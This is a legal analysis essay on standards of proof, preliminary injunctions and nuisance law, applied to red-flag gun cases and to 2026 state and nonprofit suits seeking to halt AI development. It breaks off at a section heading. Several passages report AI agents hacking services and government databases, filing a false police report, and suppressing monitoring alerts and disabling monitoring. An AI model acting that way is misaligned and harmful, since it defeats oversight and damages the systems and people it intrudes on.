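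Three years later, in *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the standard of proof. It thought it unfair to split the risk of error equally when the state wants to confine someone indefinitely, because a mistake would hurt that person far more than the state. The Court required clear and convincing evidence and left states free to demand that the proof also be "unequivocal". A later critique, *Clear but Unconvincing*, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt because of what patients stand to lose.

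In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that let judges jail defendants charged with serious crimes before trial. The government had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The justices treated detention as a way of preventing danger rather than as punishment, and pointed to the defendant's safeguards, including a lawyer, cross-examination and written reasons from the judge. They didn't have to decide whether weaker proof would be enough, because the statute already required that standard. The government also needed probable cause to believe that the defendant had committed a crime, so a prediction of danger wasn't enough by itself.

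Taking away guns raises a separate constitutional problem because the Second Amendment protects the right to have them. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. It reasoned that the government may temporarily disarm someone who poses a clear threat of physical violence to another person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026), the Court relied on old laws that, like the modern ban, involved a judge's finding about the particular person. The Court also noted that the ban lasts only as long as the restraining order.

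In *United States v. Hemani*, decided on 18 June 2026, the Court refused to let the government prosecute a man for having a gun merely because he used marijuana a few times a week. The government had not shown that his drug use made him dangerous. The historical laws it cited had also generally given people some process before they lost their liberty, whereas this ban took effect automatically. The Court called its ruling narrow and left open prosecutions that rest on individual proof of danger.

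A red-flag order issued after a full hearing fits these decisions fairly well, since a judge has made a finding about one person and the order usually expires. But the Court in *Rahimi* did not say how sure the judge must be. Because a gun order takes away a constitutional right, the lower standard in Massachusetts and Washington may protect respondents less than the Constitution requires. The loss is much smaller than confinement, though, so the Constitution may not require the clear and convincing evidence that other states demand.

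### Rulings on the red-flag laws themselves

Appeals courts in Florida and New York have upheld their states' red-flag laws. The Florida case involved a sheriff's deputy, Jefferson Davis, whose office considered him a threat after he suspected his girlfriend of infidelity. WUFT (2019) reported that the court rejected his claims that the law was vague and overbroad and violated due process.

In New York, police accused Corey Monroe of pointing a loaded shotgun at a neighbour. The trial judge declined to issue a final order, and the state appealed, according to Bearing Arms' *New York court upholds red flag law based on circular reasoning* (2024). Newsday reported that one of Monroe's arguments was that the law denied him due process because no mental-health professional had assessed him. The appeals court upheld the law in March 2024.

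The ex parte stage is easier to attack. AmmoLand's *Supreme Court's Hemani Ruling Spells Doom for Unlawful Red Flag Laws* (2026), from a gun-rights outlet, argues that *Hemani* requires a hearing before anyone loses his guns. That reads a lot into the decision. Unlike the marijuana ban in *Hemani*, red-flag laws require a judge to find someone dangerous before disarming him, and in most states he gets a full hearing soon afterwards. Still, the justices counted the lack of prior process against the government, and *Rahimi* concerned restraining orders issued after notice and a hearing. Neither decision settles whether a judge can disarm someone for two weeks without hearing from him.

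Other courts have avoided the constitutional questions. Donald Willey challenged Maryland's law because it allows seizures on a finding of mere "reasonableness". A federal judge rejected the claim because the state court had found probable cause in his case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland officials defeat challenge to red flag law seizure*. The New Jersey court that ruled for L.M.P. didn't address her Second Amendment argument. In November 2026, Florida Carry sued 14 local police agencies and the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office over alleged mistakes in seizing guns, according to Musgrave (2026), *Local police sued over red flag law*.

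### What this implies for a company's product

A developer that loses the right to offer a model loses revenue, perhaps a great deal of it, but nobody is confined to a hospital or jail. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime-pay dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that civil courts require more than a preponderance of the evidence only if a statute or the Constitution does, or in certain rare cases. The Court has limited those rare cases to unusually coercive government action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship. An order to stop selling a product is a fairly ordinary civil remedy.

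If a state law let a judge suspend a model on a preponderance of the evidence, the developer would probably struggle to show that due process required a higher standard, even if suspending its only product might bankrupt it. In *Addington*, the justices considered the kind of loss as well as its size, and they contrasted confinement with ordinary disputes about money. A free-speech claim could change the analysis, because the developer would then have more than a commercial interest at stake.

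The developer in the water-utility case also couldn't get a higher standard of proof merely by showing that forecasts about AI are unreliable, since similar doubts about psychiatry didn't win Frank Addington the criminal standard. Under *Mathews*, though, a high risk of error supports better procedure. The developer could ask for the testers' full records, a chance to cross-examine them and time to run its own tests. These might protect it more than a higher standard of proof would, especially if the dispute is about what the test results mean.

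A developer might not get all this before a temporary order. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the owner of seized property is entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate preliminary one, according to Oyez. Because *Culley* concerned forfeiture, it doesn't directly answer how soon a developer must get a hearing, but it makes it harder to claim a general right to be heard before the government acts. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* reports that Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, would apply *Mathews* only when the government withholds benefits, although many courts have used it for all kinds of property.

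A California gun case is closer to a developer's situation than most because the feared violence was someone else's. Davis Vanguard's *California Appeals Court Upholds Firearm Surrender Orders after Mass Shooting Threats* (2026) describes a father whose son had threatened a high school and was banned for life from having guns. The father had not secured his own guns and, when ordered to surrender ten, handed over three. The appeals court upheld a three-year order against him, finding clear and convincing evidence that he could not adequately keep his guns from his son and that the son posed a significant threat. By analogy, an attorney general would have to prove both that the developer cannot keep its model from attackers and that someone is likely to misuse it. California chose to require clear and convincing evidence in its gun law, and a legislature could do the same for AI models even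 if the Constitution would allow a lower standard.

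## What must be proved to get an injunction against harm that has not happened?

A state could probably use the ordinary civil standard of proof against an AI developer without violating the Constitution, but it would still have to satisfy the law of injunctions. A judge can stop harm before it occurs only if the person asking has a legal claim. The attorney general in the water-utility case must therefore show that releasing the model would be unlawful as well as dangerous. This is much easier if a statute already forbids the release.

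### The federal test

The U.S. Navy trains sonar crews off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. Environmental groups sued, claiming that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before the training. A trial judge restricted the sonar while the case continued. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy still contested.

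The Court also restated the test for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a federal judge can issue before trial. The plaintiff must show that:

- she is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which money could not later make good, if the judge refuses the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours her; and
- the order would serve the public interest.

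The lower courts had required plaintiffs with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court considered this too lenient, because a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how far courts may still use that scale.

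The change of wording didn't decide the case. The trial judge had found irreparable harm nearly certain, and the Navy's own figures implied 564 physical injuries to marine mammals. The justices ruled that the Navy should win even if the harm was irreparable, because they gave more weight to training crews to find enemy submarines. A developer whose model the military uses might make a similar argument.

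The majority did not define "likely" or explain whether exposure to a serious risk can itself be irreparable harm. The attorney general might be able to prove a 10% risk of an attack on a water utility, but almost certainly could not prove that an attack is likely before the trial ends. The Court quoted a legal treatise's warning against injunctions issued merely to prevent "the possibility of some remote future injury". This suggests many federal judges would require the attack itself to be likely.

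One remark in *Winter* may help someone seeking an injunction against a new AI model. The Court found it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and contrasted this with a new activity whose effects are completely unknown. A new AI model is closer to the second case, although developers and outside testers usually know something about the model. The remark concerned a statute designed to make agencies gather information before they act, so it would carry less weight under a law with a different purpose.

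A plaintiff who proves a violation may still not get the order she wants. In *Winter*, the groups claimed that the Navy had to write an impact statement, and the justices saw no reason to restrict its training while it wrote one. If a developer's only violation were failing to file a safety report, a judge following *Winter* might order the report and leave the model available.

### When a government enforces a statute

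California's courts require less from a government that is enforcing its own laws. Imperial County had given IT Corporation, a waste company, a permit to run a disposal site at Superstition Hills. The county understood the permit to cover waste from geothermal plants and pesticide users. Its planning director found that about 66% of the waste the site accepted over two months came from other industries. After hearings on nine days, a trial judge ordered the company to stop accepting the unauthorised waste. The company objected that the judge had not weighed the hardships on each side.

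In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the Supreme Court of California upheld the order and explained how judges should decide such requests. The government must first show a reasonable probability that it will win at trial. If the law it is enforcing specifically authorises injunctions, the judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. If it does, the judge must compare the actual harms and weigh them together with the strength of the government's case.

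The court reasoned that when a legislature forbids an activity and authorises injunctions against it, it has already judged the activity harmful. Requiring the county to prove harm would let a judge second-guess that decision. But the court refused to make the presumption of harm absolute, because an order can ruin a defendant who later wins.

IT Corporation couldn't rebut the presumption because, although it would lose substantial revenue, it could still handle the waste its permit allowed. A developer would be in much the same position if it were ordered to block a single capability, but it would have a better argument if it were ordered to withdraw its only model.

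According to a note by the law firm Severson, the presumption also covers orders that require a defendant to do something, although judges scrutinise those orders more closely. That could matter if a state wanted a developer to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

Florida's appeals courts are generally even more favourable to governments. When a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general authority to protect public health and safety), the courts presume irreparable harm and disregard whether another remedy, such as a fine, would be enough. The government must still show that it is likely to win.

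These rules excuse a government from proving harm separately, but not from proving a violation. How much they help depends on how the legislature defined the violation. If a statute forbids releasing a model without an independent safety test, the attorney general proves that the model was released untested, and the judge presumes the harm. If the statute instead forbids releasing an "unreasonably dangerous" model, she has to prove the danger just to show that she will probably win, so the presumption helps her very little.

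The California court drew support from federal decisions that upheld injunctions under statutes without comparing hardships. Those decisions predate *Winter*, in which the Supreme Court repeated that federal judges need not issue an injunction for every violation of law. A state enforcing its own statute may therefore have a better chance of getting an injunction in its own courts than in federal court.

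### Nuisance before it happens

No statute forbids the release in the water-utility case, so the attorney general would have to rely on judge-made law, most likely the law of nuisance. A private nuisance unreasonably interferes with someone's use of their land, and a public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as safe air or water. English judges long ago allowed people to sue over a threatened injury in an action called *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears". American courts call a nuisance that has not yet occurred an anticipatory or prospective nuisance.

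The person who fears the harm normally has to prove it. In *Village of Goodfield v. Jamison* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1989), a village had tried to stop a business from opening a hog transfer station, which the village expected to smell and lower property values. The trial judge put the burden of proof on the village.

A more important Illinois case concerned a chemical landfill that SCA Services ran in and beside the village of Wilsonville. The company buried PCBs, cyanide, arsenic and other poisons there, mostly in steel drums. It had a state permit for the site and, by the start of the trial, another 185 permits for individual deliveries. But the site and the village lay above an abandoned coal mine. The village, the county and the state attorney general sued to close the landfill, and the trial took 104 days.

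The plaintiffs' experts predicted two kinds of disaster. Nolan Augenbaugh, a mining engineer, testified that the ground would sink into the old mine and crack, letting water reach the waste. He had dug a trench across some cracks on a farm about half a mile away and poured green dye into a crack ten feet from the trench. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, predicted that the chemicals would mix as their containers decayed and would then explode, burn or give off poisonous gas. He couldn't predict when, and he conceded on cross-examination that he couldn't write out a precise formula for the reaction.

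The company's engineers accepted that the ground would sink, but thought the cracks would be shallow and repairable. Its main toxicologist, Raymond Harbison, called the site the most advanced scientific landfill in the country and considered a reaction between the chemicals impossible. His confidence depended on the waste staying in place. But after the site opened, the company's engineer took soil samples that were roughly nine to fourteen times as permeable as the standard the state later suggested for such landfills. Harbison also testified, wrongly, that there was no groundwater beneath the site to contaminate.

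In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order requiring SCA to close its landfill, dig up the waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land. The court found by a preponderance of the evidence that the site was a nuisance "both presently and prospectively". According to LexPlug's case brief, *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc.*, the future harm had to be highly probable. As in the benzene case, the standard of proof applied to a finding about risk.

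Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought requiring a high probability could be too rigid. Like the *Ethyl* judges, he would have accepted a smaller chance of harm when the harm would be severe.

*Wilsonville* shows that a court can issue an injunction against a company that has a permit and a confident expert. It is weaker authority for closing a business on prediction alone, because the landfill was already causing harm. Trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street, residents complained of burning eyes and nausea, and on appeal the company didn't dispute that the spills, dust and smells interfered with its neighbours' property. The plaintiffs could also examine the soil and the drums, whereas the attorney general in the water-utility case has three weeks and a simulation. Even with the physical evidence in *Wilsonville*, the Illinois Appellate Court, which affirmed the order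 before the case reached the state's highest court, called the questions "very difficult".

### Grave harm at uncertain odds

Some judges have acted on lower odds when lives were at stake. *The Black Hole Case* (Eric Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of lawsuits over dangerous experiments, draws on a 1940s dispute in eastern Kentucky. A coal company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. Similar numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge thought that some slipping was probable, but that it would take an unlikely coincidence for a slide to hit a train and kill people. He refused to stop the mining.

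In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a federal appeals court reversed the trial judge. It accepted that the odds were against a disaster but held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, that principle would let a judge forbid almost anything, since driving also risks human life. But in the case itself, the ground would probably move, and the uncertainty was mostly about whether a train would be passing when it did. In AI cases, a plaintiff might similarly prove that a model's safeguards fail repeatedly, even though a disaster would also require a capable attacker and a vulnerable target. That proof would probably not satisfy a federal judge after *Winter*, because the disaster itself would still not be likely.

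*Reserve Mining Company v. EPA* (1975), the Lake Superior case that influenced *Ethyl*, shows a more moderate response. The company was discharging about 67,000 tons of waste rock into the lake each day. After a long trial, a judge ordered it to stop immediately, which would have closed a plant with about 3,000 workers. The appeals court suspended the order within days and later assessed the evidence itself.

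The court had researchers examine tissue from deceased long-term residents of Duluth, which drew its drinking water from the lake, to help determine whether the fibres in the water were dangerous. The researchers found virtually none of the fibres in the tissue. The judges concluded that they could not call harm more likely than not. However, the federal water-pollution statute let the government act against pollution "endangering" health, and the judges held that a reasonable medical concern was enough to meet that test.

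The company had to reduce its dust emissions, but it got a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land, which it did in 1980. The compromise protected the workers' jobs but let the discharge, which the court considered a health risk, continue for another five years.

A judge can use this kind of order when harm builds up gradually, because each year of delay adds only part of the total. It would work for a hosted model whose misuse was growing slowly, but not for the planned release of a model's weights, because a developer that publishes them during its "reasonable time" can't take them back. In that case, the judge has to decide before the evidence is good whether to stop the release.

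### A tiny chance of destroying the world

The hardest version of the problem reached an American court in 2008. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider on the border between Switzerland and France. Some critics feared that the collider would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without a lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project. They argued that the U.S. government, which had helped fund the collider, should have prepared an environmental impact statement.

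Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. American involvement was too limited to bring the project under the environmental statute, so she had no jurisdiction. As Johnson recounts, she acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the possible effects, but suggested that a policy disagreement should be settled through the political process. European suits also failed. Treaties gave CERN immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

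Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case got past these obstacles. He began with an older, more lenient injunction test, under which a plaintiff needs only to raise serious questions and show that the hardships tip sharply in her favour. They always do if the alleged harm is the end of the world, so the case depends on whether the questions are serious, and few judges could work that out from the physics. After *Winter*, the plaintiff might also have to show that the disaster was likely, which nobody claimed about the collider.

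Multiplying probability by cost doesn't solve the problem. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had tried it for an earlier collider on Long Island. He assumed $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction over ten years, and a loss of $500 trillion if it happened. The net value was

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion,

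so the experiment looked slightly worse than worthless. Johnson raised the benefits to $3.0 billion and lowered the cost of extinction to $180 trillion, figures he considered just as defensible, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Posner had valued each life at only $50,000, on the theory that people pay little to avoid tiny risks. With the $5 million that economists more often used, the loss of six billion people comes to $30 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of it costs $30 billion.

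If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it makes the expected loss infinite. CERN's physicists described the risk as of no significance whatsoever, which could mean that the probability was tiny or that it was zero.

Johnson's alternative is for judges to examine the people who say that the project is safe. A judge who can't check the physics can still ask:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly;
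- whether the safety work might contain ordinary mistakes;
- whether the organisation discourages doubt;
- whether the experts have careers or money at stake.

Investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. Judges are used to evidence about an organization's culture, and a lawsuit gives them access to internal documents and sworn testimony that outsiders can't get.

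The collider did not do especially well under this test. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. By 2001, theorists had shown that the new machine might do so if space had extra dimensions. The next argument was that any black hole would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory questioned this in 2004. CERN then relied on a third argument, based partly on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, countered that a black-hole disaster still couldn't be ruled out, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Johnson thought this history justified taking the danger seriously, but he was undecided whether a judge should stop the machine.

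His method seems better suited to AI developers than to CERN, because the developers have large commercial reasons to release their models and their safety arguments are often only months old. But the method helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, and a weak assurance doesn't make the danger likely, since biased and rushed scientists can still be right. Nearly every ambitious project involves new theory and people with careers at stake, so a judge who issued injunctions on those grounds alone would stop a lot of harmless work. The method is more useful for deciding who should have to produce more evidence, or whether an independent team should repeat the safety tests before a release.

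### Who can sue at all

Before a federal judge hears this evidence, the plaintiff has to show standing, a personal stake in the case that entitles her to sue. She must have suffered a concrete injury or be about to suffer one, so a fear for humanity is not enough, even if it is sincere and well informed. The defendant must have caused the injury or be about to cause it, and the order she wants must be likely to prevent or repair it.

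Future injuries are the hardest to establish. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their calls. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs' fear depended on too many successive guesses. It acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

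A small risk can be enough if it falls on many people. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. One expert put each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule at about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get cancer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single catastrophe. If a model has a one-in-200,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of members harmed is the same, but the model will almost certainly kill none of them.

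In 2025, a federal judge rejected an early AI complaint against OpenAI for lack of standing but let the plaintiff amend most of his claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* The plaintiff, a man in Hawaii, had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake in the suit. OpenAI then argued that possible future harm was not an injury, and that barring the company from Hawaii wouldn't prevent that harm, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

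The residents of Wilsonville had no such difficulty, because the drums lay beside their homes. A state attorney general enforcing a state statute is also in a strong position, because courts recognise a state's interest in having its laws obeyed. If she sues in state court, the federal standing rules don't apply, though the state may have its own. She can then go straight to whether the developer broke the law. A private group worried about the same model might never get a federal judge to consider that question.

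## What have the lawsuits of 2026 asked courts to order against AI developers?

In the autumn of 2026, states and nonprofit groups asked American courts to stop AI developers from building new models. Florida filed a motion against OpenAI in September. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and four nonprofits sued five developers in November. They all filed in state courts, where federal standing rules don't apply. Most of their evidence concerns harm that has already happened, much of it to people who used ChatGPT. To get an order against future models, they also need to predict harm, and their cases look weakest on that point.

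### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, relies only on Florida law. Four of its ten counts allege unfair or deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The other six allege negligence (two counts), product liability (two counts), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

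Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted minors. He sued after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. OpenAI denies that its products are connected to the shooting.

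Courts can decide most of these claims without predicting future harm. On the deception counts, a judge can compare OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" with what the chatbot told teenagers. Under the Florida statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Applying that test takes some judgement, but it concerns injuries the state says have already occurred.

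In the count for defective design, Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI and Altman themselves believe ChatGPT could cause human extinction, and that this danger outweighs any benefit of the product. But on that count he asked only for damages, which a court can't award for an extinction that hasn't happened. The orders he requested in June dealt with OpenAI's existing conduct, and none would have halted the development of a model.

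The two sides also fought over which court should hear the case. In July, Florida asked a federal court to send it back to state court and called OpenAI's arguments for keeping it in federal court "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The choice matters because a federal judge might expect the state to prove irreparable harm, while Florida's courts would presume it. Uthmeier filed his next motion in Highlands County, which suggests that the case had returned to state court.

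### The September motion

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went much further than his complaint. According to WLRN, he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from:

- developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 without first giving written notice;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them;
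- misrepresenting that ChatGPT has human attributes;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The last five requested orders concern how OpenAI sells and runs ChatGPT, so the evidence of harm to users is directly relevant to them. The first covers "any" model and, read literally, would require outside approval even for a small program that transcribes speech. A judge would also have to decide who the third party is and what it must check. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, so OpenAI would be entitled to know exactly what it may not do.

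To support the first request, Uthmeier relied on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), these incidents include an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uthmeier also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

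OpenAI has acknowledged several of the incidents, so Uthmeier should have little trouble proving that they happened. It is harder to tell from them how likely future harm is. He cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. But most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The total also means little unless we know how often people use these systems. Ten thousand incidents in a million tasks would be much more alarming than the same number in ten billion.

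Florida's presumption of irreparable harm helps Uthmeier only if he shows he will probably win. He may be able to show that for his deception claims, but developing a model isn't in itself deceptive, and a model still in training has no Florida customers to injure. Public nuisance looks like a better basis for an order against training. In the June complaint, Uthmeier defined it as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and he asked the court to "halt the threat of future harm". He would still have to persuade a judge that training a new model threatens public health in Florida.

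OpenAI could also object that Uthmeier asks for more in the motion than in the lawsuit. A temporary order is supposed to keep conditions as they are until trial, and in June he didn't request a halt to development even as a final remedy. He could reply that he also asked for any further relief the court considers appropriate, or he could amend the complaint.

His most unusual argument is that OpenAI agrees with him. He wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" such an injunction and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". This is a clever use of OpenAI's calls for government action, but I don't think those calls concede much, because a company can want a rule that also binds its rivals and still oppose an order that binds it alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made this distinction in his reply, calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just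 one company".

The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Does a voluntary pause weaken the case?

Three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. If training has already stopped, a judge may question whether an order is needed.

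American courts have often dealt with defendants who stop before a judge can make them. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued a man named John Hancock for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned soon afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his resignation didn't end the case, because a defendant who stops voluntarily is free to start again. But it upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction. The government had to show a real danger that the violation would recur, not a mere possibility. The justices considered whether the promise to stop was sincere, how effective the change was and how serious the past violations had been. A Florida judge applying state law needn't follow a federal antitrust case, but would probably consider similar factors.

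OpenAI's pause in training helps it less than Hancock's resignations from the boards helped him, because OpenAI expects to resume and alone decides when. The pause also covers only its most capable models, while the motion covers all of them.

It does make harm less likely in the weeks before a full hearing, which is the period that matters most for a temporary order. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that training carries an 8% chance of a serious incident over the four months before the hearing, spread evenly over that time. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will resume after two months and a 50% chance that it will stay paused. The risk from training is then

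0.50 × 4% = 2%.

The risk has fallen by three-quarters, but only if the judge is right about OpenAI's plans, which the company could change the following week.

A pause also reduces the harm an order would do, since OpenAI would struggle to argue that an order against training is ruining it while it isn't training anyway. In the earlier formula, the pause lowers both the probability of disaster, *p*, and the harm from a needless restriction, *C*, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

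Uthmeier can also use the pause as evidence, since OpenAI apparently thought its safeguards weren't good enough to continue. A judge should be careful with that inference, because if courts treated every pause as an admission, developers would have a reason to keep training or to pause secretly.

The remaining dispute is over who decides when training restarts. OpenAI wants to decide for itself, and Uthmeier wants an independent third party to approve. A judge unsure about the danger could order a milder restriction, such as 30 days' notice before OpenAI resumes. That would burden the company little and let the state return to court with current evidence.

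A pause in training doesn't make a company's existing models safer. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The eight states

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

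The states claim that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, that many rival products lack.

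The states allege past and continuing harm, and if they prove it, the penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT that they want would be natural remedies. Similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the technology newsletter Platformer.

The states have also asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models, meaning models that can help make themselves or their successors more capable, unless the company can establish that the models are aligned with human values. Xinhua reports that only some of the states' demands include this request, so it may not appear in all eight suits.

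Once a state had proved its case about ChatGPT, the request would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, which would have to prove that a future model was safe. Colorado's red-flag law also puts the burden on a gun owner who asks a judge to end an order early, but he has to disprove the same danger that the petitioner has already proved. In these suits, the states would prove that a chatbot misled consumers and harmed teenagers, and OpenAI would have to disprove that a different model might escape the company's control. A company that lied about one risk may well be lying about another, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't prove that the second risk is real.

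Whether OpenAI could meet the condition could depend on its wording. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI would have to "ensure" that its models are aligned, while Free Press Journal reports that it would have to "show" this. OpenAI could try to show alignment with test results, and a judge could decide whether they were good enough. It probably couldn't ensure alignment, since that sounds like a guarantee about everything a model will ever do. People also disagree about what human values are. Unless a court named particular tests and passing scores, the condition would work as a ban.

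"Self-improving" also needs a definition. Developers already use AI in their own research, and one of the nonprofit leaders who sued in November complained that companies are handing AI development over to AI. The order could cover much of what OpenAI does if a model counts as self-improving when it writes some of the code for its successor, but it might restrict nothing OpenAI currently makes if the term covers only a model that retrains itself without human involvement.

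Suing separately gives the states an advantage on this request. OpenAI could offer a modified ChatGPT in Iowa and leave it unchanged elsewhere, but it can't develop a model everywhere except Iowa. So a single state that won this order might restrict the company's development nationwide, if its court has that power. But a judge in Iowa might hesitate to decide for the other 49 states.

### The San Francisco suit

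On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes a narrower freeze on increasingly advanced models that can escape human control. A judge would have to know which order the groups want, because only the broader one would ban a new model that can't escape human control.

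The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The law suits a claim about the future better than most statutes do, because it lets a court issue an injunction against a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But the groups must still show that developing these models is unfair or unlawful.

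Some of their evidence is about past incidents. They describe agents that hacked private companies, got into government databases without authorisation and submitted a false police report. The rest is about what might happen, and comes largely from the companies' own leaders and former employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His estimate is about AI in general, so a judge can't infer from it how likely any particular company's next model is to cause a disaster.

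Suing five companies answers OpenAI's complaint that Florida singled it out, but it makes the case harder to prove. An intrusion by OpenAI's agents is weak evidence about a model that Google or Meta is training. The groups will need to show either that each company's models have behaved badly or that all five share a flaw that makes such behaviour likely. They make the second argument by alleging that the systems are black boxes that their developers do not fully understand, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. But that lack of understanding makes the systems' behaviour harder for both the plaintiffs and the developers to predict.

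### Can the groups sue because they diverted resources?

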